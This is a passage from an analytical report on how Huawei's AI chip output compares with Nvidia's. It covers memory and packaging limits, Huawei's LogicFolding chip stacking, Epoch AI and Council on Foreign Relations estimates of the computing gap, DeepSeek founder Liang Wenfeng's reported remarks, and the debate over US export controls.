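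The shortage is most serious for decode and training. Epoch AI's total includes only 320,000 950DTs, and DeepSeek's reported order for 160,000 would take half of them, which helps explain why the order may take Huawei more than a year to fill. More wafers from SMIC would not solve the problem unless Huawei also found more HBM or redesigned the chip to work with slower memory.

### Packaging and testing

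A conventional AI chip has its logic dies and HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin base with very fine wiring. The packaging company has to attach every part correctly, because a single failure can waste all the expensive parts already attached. A 950DT has four dies and four HBM stacks. If each attachment succeeds 97% of the time, 78% of the packages work. With twice as many parts, 61% would work. Huawei plans to gain much of its future speed by putting more silicon in each package, so packaging could become a tighter limit.

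China starts from a strong position in chip packaging. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience packaging chips for foreign customers, and export controls cover few of the machines that join dies and wafers. Besi, a Dutch company that makes the leading machines for bonding individual dies, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced a competing machine in March 2026.

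There is little evidence that testing limits Ascend production today. Testers first check each die while it is still on the wafer, so that packaging companies don't attach expensive memory to a bad die. They test the finished chip again at full speed and temperature, which helps Huawei sort chips into versions. The leading suppliers of testing machines are Advantest in Japan and Teradyne in the United States. Teradyne needs a licence to sell to companies on the US trade blacklist, but Chinese factories can buy from Advantest or use older machines.

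### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term answer to SMIC's low density is to build circuits in layers. Tingbo He, who leads Huawei's chip development, presented this method, LogicFolding, in May 2026. The accompanying paper, *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026), describes splitting a circuit between two wafers and joining them face to face. A signal that would have crossed a long wire on a flat chip can then pass straight to the other layer.

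The manufacturer joins the two wafers by hybrid bonding, which involves polishing both very flat, pressing them together and heating them until the insulating surfaces bond and the copper contacts fuse. Kirin 2026, Huawei's first phone chip made this way, has 50 million vertical connections spaced 1.5 micrometres apart. Only 10% to 15% of them carry signals. Huawei has reached a spacing of 1 micrometre in samples of the next chip and wants 0.72 micrometres within three years, which would match the spacing of the top layer of wires.

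Huawei reports that folding raised the density from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. Epoch AI gives 113 million for N+3, the process used for the unfolded chip, but it uses a stricter measure, so the figures are not comparable. Huawei divides two transistors by the area of a small standard block of circuitry, which Ahmad and Wagner measured at 57 by 228 nanometres, giving 154 million. If the ratio between the two measures stayed the same, Huawei's goal of 400 million transistors would correspond to about 290 million by Epoch AI's measure. Huawei (2026) expects its high-end chips to reach a density equivalent to a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

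Folding also doesn't increase the number of transistors on a wafer. A two-layer chip covers less area but uses two pieces of silicon, so Huawei would still need many wafers from SMIC. If memory became easier to get, a folded Ascend could make logic the main limit again.

Stacking two active layers generates the heat of both in the space of one, and heat from the lower layer has to pass through the upper. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) argues that chips spend more energy sending signals along wires than switching transistors, so the shorter wires in a stacked chip reduce heat. In the paper's measurements, the AI processor in Kirin 2026 used 66% less power than its predecessor for the same work.

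Most of that saving comes from a lower voltage. Power is proportional to capacitance (the electrical charge a circuit stores at a given voltage), to frequency and to the square of the voltage. Huawei cut the processor's frequency by 63% and its voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, which on its own would reduce power by about 84%. But to do the same work at the lower frequency, the chip needs 2.7 times as much circuitry running at once, which should raise capacitance by the same factor. The reported saving of 66% implies that capacitance rose to only 2.2 times its previous level, about a fifth less than expected. Shorter wires probably explain the difference, since Tingbo He reports that folding shortens them by 20% in typical cores.

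The result is impressive for a phone, whose AI processor can run slowly most of the time, but a data-centre operator wants as much work as possible from an expensive accelerator. Tingbo He acknowledges that at full speed, the folded processor gives off more heat per square millimetre than the flat one, although it also does 141% more work. Ascend chips draw hundreds of watts, so they need better cooling than a phone chip, and liquid cooling may not remove enough heat from the lower layer.

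Bonding whole wafers lowers yield because it joins some good dies to bad ones. With the defect density used above, 49% of two-layer phone chips would have two good dies. That would fall to about 12% for layers the size of a 950 compute die and to less than 2% for 800-square-millimetre layers. Huawei could test dies first and bond only the good ones, but the machines that place individual dies are less precise, which is why it prefers whole wafers. In its paper, Huawei reports a yield of nearly 100% with "smart redundancy". This appears to be the yield of the vertical connections, which can have spares, rather than the share of finished chips that work. Switching off faulty cores would increase the share of usable folded Ascend chips, as it does for flat ones.

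TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* says there is little new in the idea and lists cost, heat and the need for better design software as problems. According to Caixin Global (2026), Jensen Huang called the approach sound but no threat to TSMC, which has worked on stacking for a decade. Huang is hardly neutral, since Nvidia depends on TSMC. But Kirin 2026 proves only that Huawei can fold selected parts of a small chip.

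Huawei plans to improve its folding process over several generations of phone chips before using it for Ascend. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*, the first folded Ascend chip will be the 990, around 2030, and later chips will have three or more layers. Chinese companies can import most of the machines they need to make two layers. Additional layers require more connections through the silicon, and export controls cover many of the tools for making those connections.

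Folding could eventually ease the memory problem too. On an ordinary chip, data from memory enters at the edges. Doubling the length of a die's sides quadruples the area for computing but only doubles the total edge length. Huawei wants to place memory above or below the logic so that connections can cover the whole surface. Huawei would still need a manufacturer to supply the memory.

Nvidia is expected to stack logic earlier, in its Feynman generation in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that two layers of TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process would give Feynman more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 137 million for the unstacked Ascend 970 of the same year. Nvidia may use an older process for one of the layers, which would reduce its advantage. A fully folded Ascend on SMIC's N+4 would have about 274 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030.

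## How far Huawei's total computing power trails Nvidia's

A chipmaker's yearly output of computing power is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the speed of each chip. Huawei trails Nvidia in both. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026 and Huawei will produce 1.5 million, with less than 4% of the combined computing power of Nvidia's.

### Chips times speed

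Somala and Bye, who summarized Epoch AI's work in September 2026, estimate that Nvidia leads Huawei in total computing power by "roughly 25×". In their calculation, Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its Ascend 950 is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Multiplying those fractions gives one twenty-eighth, which is close to their estimate.

Epoch AI converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same arithmetic speed in the 8-bit format FP8. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100. The 910C doesn't support FP8, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's and counts it as about 0.8 of an H100.

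| Chips made in 2026 | Number | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 1,070,000 | 0.5 | 540,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 |
| All Huawei | 1,500,000 | 0.6 | 880,000 |
| All Nvidia | 5,900,000 | 3.9 | 23,000,000 |

By this count, Nvidia's total computing power is 26 times Huawei's. The older 910C chip accounts for nearly two fifths of Huawei's total, but Huawei can make it only until its stock of imported memory runs out.

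The short and full calculations agree partly by luck. The sevenfold gap between a B300 and an Ascend 950 is for FP4, and in FP8 the B300 is only about four and a half times as fast. But Nvidia's average chip in 2026 is better than a B300, because the company has also begun making its next generation, Rubin. A B300 counts as about 2.3 H100s and a Rubin as eight or nine, so an average of 3.9 implies that about a quarter of Nvidia's chips this year are Rubins.

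Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei could be too high because it includes smuggled memory. The lower figure of 1.14 million chips assumes no smuggling and a smaller stock of old memory. With that many chips, Huawei would produce about 620,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's total would be 37 times as large. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, Huawei would reach 6% of Nvidia's total.

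### How the measure changes the answer

The next table repeats the calculation with measures other than FP8 speed. It uses an assumed mix of three quarters B300s and one quarter Rubins for Nvidia's chips. The Rubin figures, 35 PFLOPS in FP4 and 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, are from Epoch AI.

| Measure | One Nvidia chip against one Ascend 950DT | Nvidia's total against Huawei's | Huawei's share |
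|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed | 4.5 (B300) | 26 | 4% |
| FP4 speed | 6.75 (B300) | about 45 | 2% |
| Memory bandwidth | 2 (B300) | about 18 | 6% |
| DeepSeek's live service | about 3 (B200) | about 17 to 20 | 5% to 6% |

The gap between Huawei and Nvidia is widest in FP4 because Nvidia has devoted so much of its newest chips to that format and the 910C doesn't support it. The gap is narrower in memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's own bandwidth figure for Huawei in 2026 is much lower, at 1.4% of Nvidia's, but it counts only the 240,000 or so 950DTs with Chinese HBM. It leaves out the 910Cs and 950PRs, which supply about two thirds of Huawei's total bandwidth this year.

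The last row is the roughest estimate. By DeepSeek's figures, an Ascend 950DT does about a third as much work as a B200 when both give users the same speed. If that ratio held for every chip, four times as many Nvidia chips would do 12 times as much work as Huawei's. Including the Rubins raises the figure to between 17 and 20, depending on whether their advantage scales with memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed. The estimate also treats the 910C and 950PR as equal to the 950DT, which is generous to Huawei for decode.

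For training, the gap may be wider than any of these. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much useful training work as a 910C or 950DT, compared with about three times as much inference. With four times as many chips, Nvidia would lead by 30 or 40 to one in training, even without Rubin. That may overstate the gap, because the best Chinese teams have reported using about as large a share of their Ascend chips' peak speed as DeepSeek did with Nvidia's H800s.

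The size of the gap therefore varies by a factor of two or three depending on the measure, but Huawei's output is well below a tenth of Nvidia's on every measure.

### The Council on Foreign Relations estimate

Many news reports put Huawei's total computing power at 2% of Nvidia's. The figure comes from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis published in December 2025 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire's high case assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, which would give it 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's computing power in those years. His median case assumed half as many chips, which would give Huawei less than 3%, falling to 1% by 2027.

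The 2% figure is the optimistic forecast for Huawei in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's AI chip capabilities still pale in comparison to American silicon* applies it to the whole second half of the decade, but McGuire's estimates end in 2027.

McGuire's high case for 2026 gives the same 4% as Epoch AI, but from different inputs. Two million Huawei chips, half 910Cs and half 950s, would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If that is 4% of Nvidia's output, Nvidia would make about 32 million H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's 23 million. McGuire assumed more chips from both companies, and the differences nearly cancel out. McGuire also measured speed by TPP, the unit in the American export rules. A chip that doubles its speed by using numbers half as long gains nothing in TPP, so the comparison leaves out the practical benefits of FP8 and FP4 for both companies.

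McGuire's prediction that no Huawei chip would beat the H200 before the end of 2027 is already out of date. Huawei now plans to have the 960DT ready in the first quarter of 2027, with about the same FP8 speed as the H200 and twice its memory bandwidth.

Both estimates compare only Huawei and Nvidia. Counting every manufacturer in the two countries would widen the gap in production. McGuire calculates that Google's own AI chips had about a third as much computing power as all of Nvidia's in 2025. Cambricon's would add only 12% to Huawei's total if it made 300,000 of its best chip. But Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, at home and in rented data centres abroad, so the gap in the computing power they can use is narrower.

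### Epoch AI's forecast to 2030

For later years, Epoch AI counts only the Huawei chips that Chinese HBM could support. This count is stricter than the one behind the 26-to-one figure, and it puts Nvidia's lead in 2026 at nearly 200 to one. Epoch AI treats the lead as the product of two factors.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
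| Arithmetic speed per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total arithmetic speed | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Chinese memory output grows quickly in this forecast, but Nvidia's chips also become much faster per gigabyte of memory. By 2028 Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents a year and Nvidia nearly 100 million. More memory alone would no longer close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provide in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

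Epoch AI offers a rough scenario for 2030 rather than a proper estimate. If Chinese factories make far more memory than most analysts expect, and the Ascend 980 is twice as fast as the 970, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. The scenario doesn't include Nvidia's 2030 output, which will presumably be higher than in 2028, so Huawei's output would be a smaller percentage of Nvidia's in the same year.

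Somala and Bye put Huawei "around four years behind" Nvidia in both chip speed and total output through 2030, while the full report puts the chip lag at three to four years. Nvidia's B200 arrived in late 2024, and the first Ascend chip that should come close to it is the 970, planned for late 2028. Somala and Bye also write that Huawei's latest roadmap aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations. If they mean FP4, the 970 would reach about 14 PFLOPS, slightly more than Nvidia's 2025 B300, and the lag would be about three years. That is hard to reconcile with the 8 PFLOPS Huawei has given for the 970.

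Several of the assumptions behind these numbers could fail:

- **Memory.** CXMT has to raise its HBM production twentyfold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. It could do better or worse.
- **Other limits.** Epoch AI assumes that HBM remains the tightest limit. If packaging or logic dies run short first, Huawei will make fewer chips than the forecast says.
- **Nvidia's share.** Epoch AI has Nvidia taking 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in the next two years.
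- **Nvidia's next chip.** Rubin Ultra, its main product for 2028, could have anything from 192 GB to 1 TB of memory, and Epoch AI expects it to be between one and two times as fast as Rubin.

Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia's lead over Huawei's domestic output stays above 20 to one through 2028. The forecast would therefore be wrong if Huawei made more than about five million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028, which is about five million Ascend 960 chips. An earlier sign that the forecast is wrong would be Huawei delivering well over the 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI thinks Chinese memory can support this year, provided the extra memory isn't smuggled.

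Huawei could also do better than the forecast by using ordinary memory in more of its chips, as it seems to do in the 950PR, but its roadmap to 2029 shows no such plan. This would become more attractive if models like DeepSeek's V4 keep reducing how much memory a chip has to read, though Nvidia could benefit from the same models. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could also catch up if it had access to advanced lithography machines, but doesn't expect Chinese-made ones until after 2030.

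### What Liang Wenfeng told investors

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, has given much shorter estimates of how far China is behind. Most come from one set of leaked minutes, from a meeting of about four hours with investors in DeepSeek's first fundraising round. The minutes spread online in July 2026, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that they are genuine. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported for Bloomberg that DeepSeek then suspended its second round, partly because the online reports annoyed Liang. That makes it likely that details of a real meeting leaked, but it doesn't confirm that the minutes' wording is accurate.

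The fullest account in English is Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. According to the minutes, DeepSeek thinks it is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and wants to cut the gap to between three and six. It has achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. Liang traced all the differences in talent, models and applications to "differences in computing power resources". Other reports give a range of six to 18 months, which comes from Li (2026), *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, and describes China's whole AI industry.

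DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of it delivered in the two months before the meeting. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* identifies the 16,000 accelerators that Huawei had allocated to DeepSeek as Ascend 950s. In FP8, these are equal to about 8,000 H100s. If Liang included them in the 20,000, more than half of DeepSeek's computing power still came from other chips, presumably Nvidia's. ChinaTalk also quotes a remark that larger internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". Liang's main reason for buying from Huawei was to support a domestic hardware industry.

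Liang was optimistic about the hardware itself. In Zhang's account, the minutes describe the Atlas 950 as comparable with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price, with production capacity as the main constraint and most of the software problems expected to be solved within a year. The Chinese-language outlet TechNews 科技新報 made this sound stronger with a headline that Huawei could shake off Nvidia in one year, although the article's summary has Liang saying only that a historic window for replacing foreign chips has opened. Solving the software problems would not give Huawei enough chips to replace Nvidia.

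The report in The Information that Liang expects training chips from Huawei soon rests on two unnamed people and not on the leaked minutes.

### Months behind in models, years behind in chips

Liang's 12 to 18 months and Epoch AI's four years can both be right, because they measure different things.

| What is behind | By how much | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models | 12 to 18 months | Leaked minutes |
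| Huawei's largest systems | About two years | Liang's comparison with the GB200, which Nvidia launched around the end of 2024 |
| Huawei's chips | Three to four years | Epoch AI's comparison of speeds |
| Huawei's total output | About four years | Somala and Bye |

Huawei's large systems can trail Nvidia's by less than its individual chips do, because Huawei can put more chips in each system. The gap between AI models can also be smaller than the gap in hardware, because developers can use better methods, need only a small part of a country's chips, and can use chips that Huawei didn't make.

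McGuire estimates that the computing power used for a leading training run has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a run with Liang's "one-twentieth" of the computing power of today's leading run would match a leading run from about two years ago. If DeepSeek's models are only 12 to 18 months behind, more efficient methods have made up for the other six to 12 months. This is a modest advantage, and DeepSeek could lose it if American companies adopt the same methods, most of which it has published.

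Liang's figure of one twentieth is close to Epoch AI's one twenty-fifth only by coincidence. He compared one Chinese laboratory's computing power with that of its American rivals, while Epoch AI compared Huawei's and Nvidia's annual production, wherever the chips go.

Liang and Epoch AI disagree most about Huawei's systems. An Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips is about three times as fast as a GB300 rack in FP8, so a customer could reasonably call the two comparable if their prices were in proportion. Cunningham also found Liang's rule of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip reasonable for inference. Neither point conflicts with Epoch AI's total, because Liang said production was the problem.

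### The dispute over export controls

McGuire thinks the American export controls are working and should stay. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called them a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own technology. The two disagree less than they seem to, because they are mainly talking about different rules. One set keeps advanced lithography machines and HBM out of Chinese factories, and the other keeps Nvidia's finished chips from Chinese customers. The US government could keep the first set and relax the second.

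There is strong evidence that the controls on manufacturing explain much of the gap. In 2019, when TSMC still made its chips, Huawei specified the original Ascend 910 at 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's A100, which came out a year later, reached 312 trillion. Huawei's designers were therefore close to Nvidia when they had access to the same class of factory. SMIC, which now makes Huawei's chips, packs transistors about half as densely as TSMC does, and the supply of HBM limits how many of its best chips Huawei can produce. Without the controls, Nvidia would probably still lead Huawei, as it leads AMD, but surely by less than 26 to one.

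The rules on finished chips are harder to judge. McGuire's best evidence is a calculation that if Nvidia had sold China three million H200s in 2026, the country would have gained more computing power than McGuire expected it to produce in any single year before 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's later figures support this, since three million H200s have more than three times the total FP8 speed of all the chips Huawei will make this year. Liang's complaint about computing power, if genuine, also carries weight because Liang is well placed to know.

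Nvidia can cite the fall in its share of the Chinese market, which was 95% by its own count before the controls and 34% by IDC's in the first half of 2026. Developers have also begun to leave CUDA. DeepSeek, for example, moved most of its training kernels to TileLang. Epoch AI credits the controls with holding Huawei back but accepts part of Nvidia's argument. It describes a possible "flywheel", in which Chinese laboratories that can't get enough Nvidia chips push Ascend to its limits and show Huawei what to fix, and the next chips and software then attract more laboratories. Nvidia improved CUDA in much the same way with American laboratories. Epoch AI calls the Chinese version "nascent" and notes that the laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

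McGuire replies that Huawei can't use the opening because it already sells every chip it can make. More Nvidia chips would therefore add to China's computing power and take little business from Huawei. Eric Xu's admission that Huawei can't meet demand at home supports this. Nvidia's side can answer that the damage comes more slowly, since a kernel library that a shortage prompted developers to write for Ascend will still exist after the shortage ends. Cunningham goes further and suggests that the controls increasingly influence how Chinese developers design their models rather than whether they can build them.

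Events since December 2025 have weakened both arguments. McGuire thought China's refusal to import the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. The US government then allowed H200 sales to China, but by late February Nvidia had earned nothing from them. Beijing evidently wants domestic chips enough to give up some computing power for them. This also weakens Nvidia's argument, because looser American rules can't keep Chinese developers on CUDA if their own government discourages them from buying Nvidia's chips. Beijing took this position only after years of American restrictions, as Nvidia could point out, but Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018, well before the controls on AI chips.

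Both sides also have reasons to describe Huawei as strong or weak. An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2025) noted how much Huang had praised Huawei that year, while export controls were part of the trade talks. A strong Huawei helps Nvidia's argument that the controls have failed. McGuire takes the gap as proof that the controls work, whereas Tom's Hardware suggests that there is less reason for them if Huawei can't catch up. The ratio alone supports neither conclusion, since it doesn't show how large the gap would be under different export rules.

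The evidence suggests that export controls on chipmaking machines and memory have greatly reduced what Huawei can make. Controls on finished chips seem to reduce China's computing power now but help Huawei's software later, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

### Huawei's answer to the gap

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, responded in an interview that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, put on its front page in June 2025. Ren admitted that Huawei's chips were a generation behind but said there was "no need to worry", because clusters of them could match the best foreign systems. *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls* (Lim, 2025) reports that Ren also counted on open-source design and chip packaging. In *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, Schneider (2025) was struck more by Ren's warning that China would never catch up with the United States without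 basic research.

Clusters help a customer who needs one very fast machine, but they don't add to Huawei's total computing power, because the chips in a supernode are unavailable to other customers. Even using the high production figures, McGuire calculated that Huawei could build only about 600 full-size Atlas 950s by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 of Nvidia's racks.

Better networks and software can raise the share of a chip's peak speed that does useful work, but only up to a limit. Well-run training jobs already use about 30% to 35% of peak speed on either company's chips. Even if Huawei somehow reached 100% while Nvidia's share stayed the same, Huawei's useful output would roughly triple, and a 26-to-one Nvidia lead would shrink to about nine to one.

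Cheap electricity is the remaining part of the case, and McGuire agrees that China equals or surpasses the United States in power generation. But cheap electricity matters less with Huawei's newer chips. Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a GB300, while a 910C uses three times as much. Electricity also isn't what limits Huawei. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, all the chips it makes in 2026 would draw about 2.3 gigawatts, a little more than twice the planned capacity of DeepSeek's one site in Inner Mongolia.
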